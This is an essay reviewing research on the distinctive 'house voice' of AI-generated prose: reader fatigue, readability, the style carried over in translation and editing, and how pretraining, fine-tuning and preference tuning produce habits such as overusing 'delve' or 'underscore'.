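In July 2026 an OpenAI employee offered a different explanation of why so many people dislike the house voice, arguing that the prose is fine but readers are tired of constantly meeting the same mannerisms. A reader of the newsletter Interconnects had earlier made much the same point, suggesting that if we cloned the best human writer a billion times, everyone would soon be sick of that writer's quirks. The same reader had loved Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations for a week before tiring of the phrase "imagine a football field".

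This exposure argument works well for some habits. Few people would object to a single "tapestry", but the word was in 23% of GPT-4o's texts, so someone who reads ten has a 93% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.77¹⁰). *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports 2,787 uses of an even more innocent phrase, "one of the most", in a large collection of model text and 870 in the human collection. The similarity between models increases this exposure, because a reader who is tired of ChatGPT's habits can't fully escape them by switching to Claude.

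The argument also depends on a single text in the house voice being unobjectionable to someone who has never seen another. That is harder to defend, because many of the measured differences, such as the nearly doubled number of tricolons (groups of three parallel phrases), are large enough for a reader new to chatbots to notice in one document.

A difference from the human average isn't a fault in itself, and good writers are often far from average. But the cloned writer in the thought experiment would have to be very unusual. Suppose the human writers in the made-up example have a standard deviation of 1 on each feature. About 2% of them would then be as far out as model A on any one feature, but practically none would be that far out on all ten independent features. Correlations between real features would make the combination less rare, and nobody seems to have measured how far individual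 human authors are from the average on the same scale as the models.

There is also some evidence that the prose is harder to read than human writing. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, tested nine recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and two Chinese developers. They counted constructions that earlier experiments found slow readers down. All nine models were more likely than people to give lifeless subjects verbs that normally need a living one, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail". All nine also used more pairs of words that never occur together in a large sample of human text. In conversation, most of them strung more nouns together than people did, as in "horror movie soundtrack generator". One coding session with Claude Opus 5 contained the phrase "verified red against the original" four times.

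To check whether the content required such wording, Clark and colleagues machine-translated the models' sentences into Japanese and back into English. Many of the difficult constructions became rarer, so roughly the same content could have been expressed more simply. Machine translation flattens most people's style, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. But text from the older Llama models changed little when translated the same way, so flattening can't be the whole explanation.

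The human comparison has weaknesses too. For conversation, the researchers used film and television subtitles, which are probably easier to follow than a real discussion of the same subjects. They also counted difficult constructions but didn't time anyone reading the texts. The results give reason to doubt that the prose is fine, but they don't show how much trouble it causes readers.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons on these measures of difficulty. This counts somewhat against the exposure argument, because the text itself changed, regardless of how much AI prose readers had already seen.

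To test directly whether readers dislike model prose only because they see so much of it, researchers could show unlabelled texts by models and by people to two groups, one that uses chatbots every day and one that hardly ever does. If exposure is the whole problem, the second group should like both kinds of text equally, and a company could help by giving users different default styles or by changing the style before everyone gets tired of it. If the second group also prefers the human texts, the company will have to improve the prose itself, not just change its mannerisms.

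## What happens to another author's style in translation and editing

Unlike writing from scratch, translating or editing a text can damage another author's style. If the same habit appears in a model's translations of ten different novelists, it must come from the model or from the two languages. Editing is a simpler test because the original and the edited version are in the same language, so anyone can compare them directly.

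### Traces of the source language

Any translation may carry traces of its source language, which linguists call translationese. *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization* (Scalena, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from *Pinocchio*. The smallest model tested translated "Il mare ne fa di questi scherzi" almost word for word as "The sea makes of these jokes", which is unnatural in English. One of the book's human translators wrote "The sea plays funny tricks".

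Human translators leave such traces too, though usually fainter ones. English translations also differ from text originally written in English in ways that don't depend much on the source language. For example, Olohan and Baker found that translations include the optional "that" after "said" more often.

The sentence about jokes reflects the influence of Italian rather than the model's default style, and the same model would make different mistakes with a Polish novel. A habit of the default style should appear whatever the source language is, and also when the model writes its own text.

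### Ken Liu and ChatGPT

Zhou and Cheng (2025), in *Stylistic variation across English translations of Chinese science fiction*, compared translations by ChatGPT-4o with those of Ken Liu, the Chinese-American writer who translated Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem*. They took thirteen works by several Chinese authors from Liu's first collection of translations and had GPT-4o translate each one into English five times, using a one-line prompt, to see how much the style varied by chance. They then split the texts into passages of at least 100 words and matched each of Liu's passages with its counterpart from every run.

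They scored the passages on two of Biber's dimensions. The first runs from involved to informational, and the second measures how narrative a text is. A feature's loading shows how closely it goes with a dimension. Past-tense verbs are the best indicator of narrative, with a loading of 0.90. Third-person pronouns have a loading of 0.73 and present participial clauses 0.39. Present-tense verbs (−0.47) and adjectives lower a text's narrative score.

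To test whether each translator's style changes from story to story, Zhou and Cheng first calculated what share of the variation between passages depends on the story. On the first dimension, this share was 7.7% for Liu and between 4.0% and 5.6% for GPT-4o's five runs, and they conclude that Liu adapts more to each story. The evidence for this is weak, because on the narrative dimension Liu's 7.6% falls within the range of GPT-4o's runs, 4.8% to 9.6%, and there is no second human translator to show whether Liu is typical.

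GPT-4o has a fairly stable default way of translating. When it translated a story five times, none of the differences between the versions was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

GPT-4o and Liu barely differed on the first dimension, with no significant difference in nine of the thirteen stories. This is a little surprising, because Milička and colleagues found that models drift towards informational prose when they continue a text. Perhaps having a source text to translate prevents that drift. On the narrative dimension, however, GPT-4o scored significantly higher than Liu in twelve stories.

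Part of that gap comes from tense. Chinese verbs have no tense, so the translator of a story like *Call Girl* has to choose one. Liu chose the present in the passage that Zhou and Cheng examine, which ends "She does not cry." GPT-4o used the past in all five runs. Zhou and Cheng think that Liu's present tense suits a story that blurs the line between real and unreal, and that GPT-4o's past tense is a safe, one-size-fits-all choice. They may be right, but Liu may be the unusual one, since most English novelists also use the past tense. In the continuation experiments, models also matched human authors rather well on how narrative a text was.

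The participial clauses are better evidence of a default style. In *Folding Beijing*, a city folds itself up at dawn. Liu mostly describes the skyscrapers' movements as a series of completed actions: "then they broke again, folded again, and twisted their necks and arms". GPT-4o has them bow, "cutting their bodies at the waist, heads meeting feet, pressing tightly together". The difference in the rate of these clauses was large in eleven of the thirteen stories. Reinhart and colleagues found the same excess in GPT-4o's own English prose, so the habit appears both in translation from Chinese and in original writing, and across several authors.

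Some of GPT-4o's participles could also be translationese. Chinese often strings verbs together without a conjunction, and an English participle is a handy way to translate the second verb, so other human translators might use more participles than Liu does. Someone would have to commission a second human translation of the same stories to find out.

### Four models translating into Dutch

Studying one model reveals little about whether different models translate alike. *Diversity and Homogenisation in Generative AI Translation* (Shterionov, van Helleman and Vanmassenhove, 2026) compared human translations from English into Dutch with those of four models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Jamba 1.5 and the older mBART. The texts were 1,000 sentences each of news, literature and poetry.

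They measured lexical diversity in several ways. The simplest is the type/token ratio, which Baker also used. Another, MTLD, is roughly the average number of words before a text's type/token ratio drops below a fixed level. They measured grammatical diversity by how evenly a text uses the different forms of one dictionary word, such as "loop", "loopt" and "liep" for the Dutch verb meaning "walk".

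In literature, the models' text was about as varied as the human text, which had a type/token ratio of 0.206 against 0.197 to 0.209 for the models. In news, the human text was slightly more varied on most measures, with a ratio of 0.232 against 0.211 to 0.227. The gap was big only in poetry, where the human ratio was 0.338 and the best model's was 0.303.

But the human poems were Dutch originals, and the models worked from English translations of them. The study therefore compares poets' own words with text that has been translated twice. Some variety was probably lost in the first translation, before any of the four models saw the text. Shterionov and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the gap.

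The evidence on convergence is mixed as well. The three newer models, Jamba, GPT-4o and DeepSeek, had very similar diversity scores in news and literature despite their different architectures. A classifier based on word frequencies was generally most accurate at identifying human text, followed by mBART's, and was less accurate at telling the three newer models apart. This fits the idea that the models share a style with small individual differences.

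The researchers also sorted the sentences into five clusters by vocabulary. The newer models' sentences were spread across the clusters in nearly the same way, which the researchers count as a sign of convergence. This is weak evidence, because the clusters barely differed, with silhouette scores below 0.005 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation, and the human sentences were spread in almost the same way too. In news, the largest cluster contained 78.3% of the human sentences and 76% to 78% of each model's.

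None of these measures counts contrasts, tricolons or participial clauses, so three models could have equally varied vocabularies and quite different mannerisms. The models also translated isolated sentences, which leaves little room for habits that develop over a paragraph. A high score for one text doesn't rule out sameness between texts, because a model could use as many different words as a human translator in every book and still use the same ones each time.

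### Asking for a particular translator

A publisher who disliked a model's default style could ask it to translate in someone else's. Scalena and colleagues tested this with novels from seven languages, including *Crime and Punishment* and *Dream of the Red Chamber*, each of which already had English translations by two different people. They used two versions of Google's Gemma 2 and one of Meta's Llama 3.1, all small models.

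For each novel, the researchers first trained a classifier to say whether a paragraph came from the first translator, the second translator or a model. It was right 86% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing. All three had translated the same book, so the original author can't account for the differences. But the model's translations were sometimes clumsy, as in "The sea makes of these jokes", and the classifier may have relied on that as much as on style.

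The researchers then tried several ways of making a model write more like one of the two translators. In one, they put twenty paragraphs by that translator into the prompt. In another, they gave the model a description of the translator's style, which GPT-4o had written after comparing examples.

They also tried steering, which changes the model's internal state while it translates. They ran the model on twenty source paragraphs, once with the translator's version and once with its own, and recorded its internal activity. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, broke this activity into many features, few of which are active at once. They picked the 40 features that best distinguished the translator's versions from the model's. During translation, they set those features to values typical of the translator and multiplied the effect by a chosen strength. For comparison, they tested ReFT,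 an existing method that learns a small correction to the internal state from the same twenty examples.

The table gives the average probability that the classifier assigned to the intended translator.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Description of the style | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Twenty examples | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
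| Steering with the autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| ReFT | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

Steering did about as well as examples, and it was faster because the model didn't have to read twenty paragraphs before each translation. The two methods also seem to work similarly inside the model. A simple detector trained on the internal activity of models given examples could also detect when steering had succeeded.

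All the methods helped, so the default isn't fixed, but none came close to a convincing imitation. Even in the best case, the classifier assigned 62% of the probability to the model or the wrong translator. Current models are far larger than these three and may do much better.

The classifier's scores also call for some caution, because a text can evidently be classified as human without having anything a reader would recognise as the translator's style. When the researchers raised the steering strength to 150, the classifier labelled almost all the output human for some languages, although the text had become nonsense. At the moderate strength used for the table, the translations were still readable.

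### What readers notice

In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) had fifteen people who read a lot of fiction compare published English translations with AI ones. The source texts were the openings of fifteen recent novels in French, Polish and Japanese. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 produced a new translation of each opening, about 8,000 words long. Two readers read both versions of each opening without knowing which was which. At least a day later, they compared the versions again in passages of about 300 words.

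After reading the whole excerpts, readers preferred the human version in 19 of 30 cases, which could easily be chance. They clearly preferred it in the shorter passages, choosing it in 522 of 772 cases. Preferences also depended heavily on the book. Readers chose the machine's version in 88% of passages from one novel and only 4% from another.

They complained mostly about the effort of reading. In 15 of the 30 readings of a machine translation, they criticised the sentence structure, and one reader called the prose "abrupt and choppy". They marked 101 words per thousand as poor in the machine versions and 43 in the human ones. The poorly rated words were also spread less evenly within a book in the machine versions.

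After reading both versions, the readers correctly identified the machine's in only 17 of 30 cases. In 28 of the 30, they assumed that the version they preferred was the human one. Some relied on em dashes, or on the belief that AI avoids swearing, and did no better than chance. One reader noticed French sentence structure in a translation from French and decided that a machine must have written it, but it was the human translator's work.

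Saldanha's first requirement for a translator's style is that readers feel they can recognise it. These readers mostly couldn't, at least in translations into English. But Ferstler and colleagues tested a multi-step process rather than a model's default. Claude first wrote guidelines on each book's register and terminology, GPT-5.4 translated in short chunks, and both models then reviewed the drafts for voice and style, among other things. The researchers also standardised surface details such as quotation marks. A plain request to translate might have left more of the models' default style in the text.

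In a small follow-up, five readers compared human and machine translations of two books into Spanish, French, Polish and Japanese. They preferred the human version in 103 of 111 passages, and four of the five correctly identified the machine translation. The four recognized it largely by its translationese and missing vocabulary. For example, the human translator into Polish used "nekrolog" (obituary), while the machine used a phrase meaning "posthumous press articles". Five readers are too few for a firm conclusion, but good results in English may not carry over to other languages.

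Three automatic measures of translation quality scored the machine versions above the human ones, but the readers disagreed. Scalena and colleagues relied on Comet, a measure from the same family, to conclude that imitating a translator doesn't make a translation worse, so readers might disagree with that conclusion too.

### When a model edits

Far more people use chatbots to polish emails than to translate novels. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) used more than 880,000 texts to study how such editing affects the writer's own style. The final version appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026.

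Stories on Reddit, local news articles and abstracts of computer science papers all became more alike in the complexity of their language after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But other things also changed in those years, and the abstracts had been converging since before the release, so the researchers also tested the models' effect directly. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro either rephrase 2,000 stories and abstracts from before ChatGPT or correct their syntax and grammar. In ten of twelve combinations of model, instruction and type of text, the variation in complexity shrank significantly, in one case by half.

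In their main test, they checked whether a writer's traits can still be inferred after a model has edited the text. They used essays, speeches in Congress and other writing by people with known traits, such as age, politics and personality. They trained classifiers to predict these traits from the original texts, then ran the same classifiers on the edited versions. Accuracy, measured by the F1 score, fell by about six points on average but stayed above chance.

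Six points sounds minor, but the classifiers weren't very good to begin with. It is more informative to ask how much of their advantage over guessing disappeared:

share lost = (score on originals − score on edited texts) ÷ (score on originals − score from guessing)

| Trait | Original texts | Edited texts | Guessing | Share of advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
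| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political affiliation | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

By this calculation, editing removed between a third and a half of the usable signal for most traits and nearly all of it for age.

The errors also leaned in particular directions. After editing, the classifiers more often took the writers for older people, men and Democrats, and for people with stronger moral concerns but less empathy. The shifts for age and politics were large and the one for gender was small. The texts moved towards one kind of writer, as a house voice would move them, whereas blurring alone should have produced errors in all directions. Human readers weren't asked, so these results don't show that the edited texts would give people the same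 impression.

The classifiers were trained only on unedited text, so some of the signal may have changed form instead of disappearing. A classifier trained on edited texts might recover part of it. Sourati and colleagues partly checked this by examining individual links between words and traits in the edited texts. Several survived. Anxious and moody people still used more negative emotion words, with a correlation of 0.190 before editing and 0.199 after, but women's greater use of such words was no longer statistically significant. Some of the links they describe as weakened had barely changed. For example, the correlation between extraversion and pronouns fell from 0.064 to 0.055, which was enough for it to lose statistical significance.

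### A rule against changing more than asked

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under the October 2025 version, a model asked to "transform" a text, such as by translating it or changing its format, should leave alone every aspect of the text that it wasn't asked to change. Users and developers can override this rule, but only explicitly.

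OpenAI gives the example of a developer who asks the model to add type labels to a short function that contains a bug, and to return only the code. The model should leave the bug in, though it may change a 0 to 0.0 because the new labels require it. In a live chat, the model should still leave the bug in but tell the user about it.

Nobody could follow the rule literally when translating, since a translation changes every word. The code example suggests a more workable reading, in which the model changes what the new language requires and keeps the rest as close as it can. On that reading, the tense in *Call Girl* is like the 0.0, because English requires a tense and GPT-4o had to supply one. The past tense doesn't break the rule, even if the present would have been better.

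The participles in *Folding Beijing* are harder to excuse, because Liu's version shows that English can manage with fewer. But counting them in the English text can't prove that the translation is unfaithful, so both versions have to be compared with the original. If the Chinese sentence is continuous, a chain of participles may be more faithful to it than Liu's separate actions.

Any translation will have some style besides the author's, because the source text leaves thousands of choices to the translator, and anyone who makes that many choices will have habits. This is true of Liu, Bush and Jull Costa as well as of language models. But it doesn't show that a model's translations must have its usual style, or that the style must be equally strong for every author. Twenty examples were enough to shift even small models some way towards a particular translator. A popular model's habits could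 also affect a large part of what gets translated, while a human translator's habits affect only the books that one person has time to translate.

Strictly following OpenAI's rule wouldn't necessarily produce better translations of novels, either. In *The Year of the Rat*, a character breaks off in the middle of a remark about life. GPT-4o translates it as "Living is really fucking…", which almost certainly follows the Chinese. Liu leaves out the swearing and writes "Living is so …". Zhou and Cheng admire his restraint, but it oversteps OpenAI's rule. Readers of fiction may want a translator who takes such liberties, but someone who needs a contract or a witness statement translated does not.

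The rule is much easier to apply to editing, because the editor can always leave a sentence as it is. A user who asks for a rephrased text wants new wording, but a model that is asked to correct grammar breaks the rule if it makes the text sound like somebody else. Sourati and colleagues found similar losses with both instructions, although correcting mistakes itself removes some clues to who the writer is.

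Their experiment can't show that OpenAI's current models break the rule, because they tested GPT-3.5, which is years older than the rule, and one model each from Meta and Google. OpenAI concedes, though, that its deployed models don't yet fully behave as the document describes. A researcher could easily check how far they fall short on this point by planting ten grammatical errors in a page of good prose, asking a model to correct the grammar, and counting how many other things it changed.

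## Which stage of training produces the voice

In Milička and colleagues' tests, a base model, Llama 3.1, stayed closest to the human writing. This suggests that most of the voice comes from later stages of training, and the other evidence mostly agrees. It is harder to tell how much comes from the example answers and how much from the raters, because many researchers have compared only a base model with the finished assistant.

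### What base models already have

Zhang, Ebrahimi and colleagues used SurfacePrint, their set of 97 typographic features, to compare base models with assistants. They picked five families of open models whose developers had published both versions. Each model answered questions from Reddit and Stack Exchange and wrote short stories, and the researchers then used a classifier to distinguish its texts from posts by people. The table gives the AUROC scores (0.5 is chance) for texts without spaces or line breaks.

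| Model family | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.744 | 0.880 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.709 | 0.958 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.840 | 0.978 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.754 | 0.963 |
| Average | 0.771 | 0.917 |

The researchers conclude that models pick up typographic habits in pretraining and that later training strengthens them. The second claim holds for every family except Llama 2, but the evidence for the first is weaker. The features include the share of apostrophes that are curly and the share of dashes that are em dashes, and all the human texts came from websites where people type into a box. The base models were given little more than a question and the label "Answer:", which might lead to textbook prose as easily as to a Reddit post. A textbook by a human author would probably look different from Reddit too, so part of the 0.771 may just be the difference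 between Reddit and the rest of the web.

The difference in prompts is a smaller problem. The researchers asked the assistants to answer maths questions "like a helpful person on Math StackExchange" and gave the base models no such instruction. That should have made the assistants' answers look more human, yet they were easier to detect than the base models' answers.

SurfacePrint doesn't measure vocabulary, so it can't show when a model starts to overuse "underscore". Developers also have a practical reason to train assistants to use headings and bold type, which chat windows display properly, but no such reason for "underscore".

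In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscores", that GPT-3.5 used more than human authors did and that had become much more common in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason. "Delves", for example, went from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words. To look for the source of this vocabulary, they searched the kinds of text that OpenAI had probably used for pretraining. The words were far rarer in Wikipedia, news and scientific abstracts than in GPT-3.5's own abstracts.

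They also checked a popular theory that "delve" came from a regional variety of English, such as Nigerian English. None of the varieties they examined used the words especially often, but most of the samples had only about a million words, too few to say much about a rare word.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to name one thing in each of 96 categories, eight times each. Asked for a tree, they said "oak" 95% of the time. Asked for any word, they said "serendipity" 46% of the time, although 112 of the 122 words they gave are more common in ordinary text. On average, the top answer in a category took 63% of responses, compared with the 12% expected if the models had chosen among their answers in proportion to how common the words are.

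This rules out the simplest explanation, that models just repeat common words. Pretraining could still be partly responsible, because a word that is rare overall can be common in one context. For example, web pages about people's favourite words probably mention "serendipity" a lot.

### Chatbot text in newer training data

People have been publishing chatbot prose on the web since late 2022, so a newer base model may learn some of that voice before its assistant training begins.

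*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) offers a hint of this. It counted 24 features, such as semicolons and "in conclusion", in essays by 13 models. Llama 3.1 8B, a base model that Meta released in July 2024, overused "delve into" the most, at 178 times the rate in the Pile, a collection of training text from 2020. Mahapatra also trained four small models on the Pile alone. According to the feature counts for two of them, neither wrote "delve into" on the same essay topics.

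That is what one would expect if Llama had learned the phrase from chatbots. But the small models had 410 million parameters, compared with Llama's 8 billion, and trained on much less text, so they may have been too weak to write the kind of essay that uses "delve into".

SurfacePrint does not support the idea that chatbot text is steadily changing base models. If it were, the writing of later models should be easier to tell from people's. But OLMo 3, from late 2025, scored 0.709, lower than the 0.810 for Llama 2, from 2023. One reason may be that developers filter out chatbot text. Another may be that its formatting gets lost when people paste it into web pages, while the wording survives. A proper test would compare two base models trained on the same data, one with the chatbot text and one without.

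### Learning from example answers

In supervised fine-tuning, training reduces a quantity called the loss, which for each example answer is

loss = −Σ log p(next piece of text | everything before it)

When a model is fine-tuned on many example answers, the loss is smallest if the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the examples. If 70% of the example answers end with a summary, a model that has learned them well will end about 70% of similar answers with one. So this stage tends to copy a habit about as often as it appears in the examples, whether or not anyone noticed it there. The habit can still become more common overall, because the model may also use it on requests unlike any in the examples.

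The examples often come from other models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studied OLMo 3, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data and a copy of the model after each stage (a checkpoint). One version, Think, learned from about 2.3 million answers by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Another, Instruct, started from the fine-tuned Think model and learned from 2.2 million more examples, some of them from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. If GPT-4's answers contain too many tricolons, Instruct learns to overuse them too.

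Karouzos and colleagues had each checkpoint answer every prompt 16 times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity. Preference tuning used direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.

| Version | Fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
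|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

The two versions went through the same kinds of training but lost their diversity at different points. Think had lost so much by the end of fine-tuning that preference tuning had little left to remove. Instruct inherited Think's narrowness but typically recovered about 40% of the lost diversity, apparently because it was trained on a wider range of examples. A third version skipped fine-tuning and preference tuning, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and kept 93% of the base model's diversity.

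Variety of meaning is different from style, though. On most tasks, the variety of wording held steady or rose, although varied wording can still be full of the same tics. In the Think version's stories, variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Parikh studied one-word answers, which are closer to vocabulary. He tested checkpoints from three open training pipelines and found that fine-tuning moved the models further than any other stage towards the answers that all models share. "Serendipity" appeared at this stage, and later stages changed little.

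Other results suggest a larger role for preference tuning. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the diversity of poems written by checkpoints of Tülu 3, another open model. Diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference tuning. Fine-tuning caused more than twice as large a drop in percentage points, but each stage removed about half of the diversity that remained (54% and 48%). The proportions were also similar to each other in OLMo's Instruct version, where fine-tuning removed 38% of the base model's diversity and preference tuning removed 37% of the rest. Fine-tuning may seem more responsible partly because it comes first, when there is more diversity to lose.

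Fine-tuning doesn't always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model can start out more uniform or more varied than the text it is meant to match, and that fine-tuning can bring it closer in both cases. This is expected because the loss measures how well the model predicts its training examples, so varied examples should produce a varied model, and examples written by two models should produce one that sounds like them.

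### Whether raters like "delve"

Preference tuning, by contrast, can make a habit much more common than it is in any example, if raters reward it. Juzek and Ward have run two experiments to test whether raters do reward such habits.

The first test of whether people prefer these words, in Juzek and Ward's 2024 paper, was inconclusive. People in India chose between pairs of abstracts that GPT-3.5 had rewritten, one with at least three of 21 words that language models overuse and the other with none. The 607 usable ratings showed no significant preference overall. When "delve" was in the first sentence, raters significantly preferred the other abstract, perhaps because they already associated the word with ChatGPT. Juzek and Ward also suspect that forcing the words in made some abstracts worse, for example by putting "surpasses" in a summary that doesn't describe one thing exceeding another.

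The same paper makes a more promising comparison, between the base and chat versions of Llama 2. Juzek and Ward measured each version's uncertainty about the next word, known as entropy, as it processed abstracts written by humans and by GPT-3.5. The base model's entropy was about the same for the human abstracts (1.62) and GPT-3.5's (1.63). The chat version's was lower for both, but especially for GPT-3.5's (0.89, against 1.05 for the human ones). So something after pretraining had brought Llama closer to GPT-3.5's way of writing. That change could have come from the example answers as easily as from the raters.

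Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, improved on both. They gave the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.2 3B the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 and compared the continuations. "Underscore" went from 4.3 uses per million words in the base model to 124.9 in the assistant, and "nuanced" went from 0.6 to 51.4. The size of the second increase is imprecise, because 0.6 per million is about one occurrence in the whole collection, but a rise from one to over a hundred is very unlikely to be chance. The assistant used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and 813 of them more than the human authors did. The list includes "radar", but only because a few of the abstracts were about radar.

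Juzek and Ward attribute the difference mainly to preference tuning, partly because nobody had shown that fine-tuning on examples makes models overuse words. Parikh's later results weaken that argument.

Juzek and Ward's second rating experiment is better evidence. They had Llama write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts and threw out any version that contained notorious words like "delve". They then picked 30 pairs that matched in length but differed as much as possible in their use of the words the assistant had overused. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. They excluded nearly half for failing attention checks or for other reasons such as rushing, which left 4,039 ratings. The raters chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

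That preference is statistically significant but very small. It also disappeared in pairs where one version contained "nuanced". Raters chose that version only 46.6% of the time, though Juzek and Ward hadn't planned that comparison. They acknowledge that the versions may have differed in other ways, such as sentence structure. The experiment can't show why raters liked the words. The words might be typical of younger people's English, or people skimming an unfamiliar abstract might take them as a sign of quality.

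### From a slight preference to a habit

Whether 52.4% matters depends on how training turns preferences into probabilities. Preference tuning usually tries to raise the reward without letting the model stray too far from a reference model, which is a copy from an earlier stage. Written out, it maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old model's. It is the average of log(new probability ÷ old probability) over the new model's answers. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes this movement.

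At the best compromise, no further shift of probability from one answer to another can pay for itself. That requires β × log(new ÷ old) to equal the answer's reward plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

The Bradley–Terry model, the usual way to convert ratings into rewards, sets the difference in reward between two answers equal to the log of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. For Juzek and Ward's abstracts, this is log(0.524 ÷ 0.476), or 0.096. If β is 0.1, training makes the abstracts with many overused words exp(0.096 ÷ 0.1) = 2.6 times as likely as before, relative to those with few. If β is 0.03, the factor is about 25.

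So a preference that is barely detectable in 4,000 ratings can have a noticeable effect. With the larger β, the preference still looks too weak to explain a 29-fold rise in "underscore", although a factor for whole abstracts isn't strictly comparable to a factor for one word. Either the raters who trained Llama had stronger preferences than these raters did, or some of the increase came from the example answers.

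### The pull of typical wording

Raters may also prefer familiar, predictable text when two answers are equally good. Zhang, Yu and colleagues call this typicality bias and trace repetition in models' answers to it. When they had a model write a story that began "Without a goodbye", three of the answers they print open with a woman called Elara vanishing from a cold bed.

To model it, they split the reward in two:

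reward = true quality + α × log(old probability)

The second term uses the reference model's probability as a measure of how typical an answer is, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the new probability produces the factor exp(α × log(old probability) ÷ β), which is the same as the old probability raised to the power α/β. Together with the old probability that was already there, this gives

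new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality ÷ β)

For equally good answers, the last factor is the same and cancels out. This leaves the old probability raised to a power greater than 1, which shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones.

To estimate α, Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers with matching correctness scores from HelpSteer, a public collection of human ratings. Within each pair, the answer to which the Llama 3.1 405B base model assigned a higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. The size of this tendency gave α = 0.57 (standard error 0.07). A different base model gave 0.65.

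With a β of 0.1, the exponent is 1 + 0.57 ÷ 0.1 = 6.7. If the reference model gives one of two equally good answers 60% of the time and the other 40%, the odds of 1.5 to 1 become 1.5^6.7, or about 15 to 1, which is a 94/6 split. With a β of 0.5, the split would be only 70/30.

The 94/6 split applies only to answers one token long (a token is a word or piece of a word). The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but the researchers estimated α from the average per token, and the two are equal only for a one-token answer. If two 100-token answers differ in a single word, the difference between their averages is a hundredth of the difference between their totals. The exponent is then 1 + 0.57 ÷ (0.1 × 100) = 1.057, which changes a 60/40 split to 61/39.

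Using the total for long answers would also imply that raters dislike length, because every extra token makes an answer less probable. In practice, raters tend to like longer answers. The dramatic version of the result therefore suits one-word choices, such as naming a tree. In longer texts, the bias should matter most when one answer is more conventional than the other throughout.

The bias looks real. In four other preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. GPT-4 was the rater in one of these datasets, so replacing people with a model doesn't obviously remove the bias.

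But typicality bias can't explain all of the house voice, because many verbal tics are unusual words. If a reference model completes "These findings ___ the importance of" with "highlight" 60% of the time and "underscore" 40%, raising these probabilities to a higher power would make "underscore" rarer. The bias could spread "underscore" only in sentences where that word was already the most likely choice. It better explains a bland phrase like "one of the most", or the name Elara recurring in a hundred stories. The rise of "underscore" needs another explanation, such as raters who like that word or example answers that use it often.

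Much of the narrowing caused by preference tuning is a default that an instruction can change. Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked models for five answers at once instead of one, with an estimate of each answer's probability. With this prompt, Tülu's poems after preference tuning had a diversity of about 30%, two-thirds of the base model's, compared with 10.8% for an ordinary request.

### Length and formatting

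The same formula shows why length is so easy to reward by accident. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give two equally good answers, one of 100 words and one of 200. If raters choose the longer one 55% of the time, the difference in reward is 0.2. With a β of 0.1, the longer answer becomes 7.4 times as likely as the shorter one, which moves the split from 50/50 to 88/12. If the reward model has learned to add another 0.2 for each additional hundred words, a 300-word answer gains by the same factor again, and the formula sets no length at which these gains stop.

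These numbers are invented, but raters don't have to be foolish to prefer longer answers. A longer answer often contains more of what the user wanted, and it takes time to check whether the last paragraph added anything. Longer answers also leave more room for a closing summary or a third example. It matters that Juzek and Ward matched their pairs for length, because otherwise the raters might have been choosing by length rather than wording.

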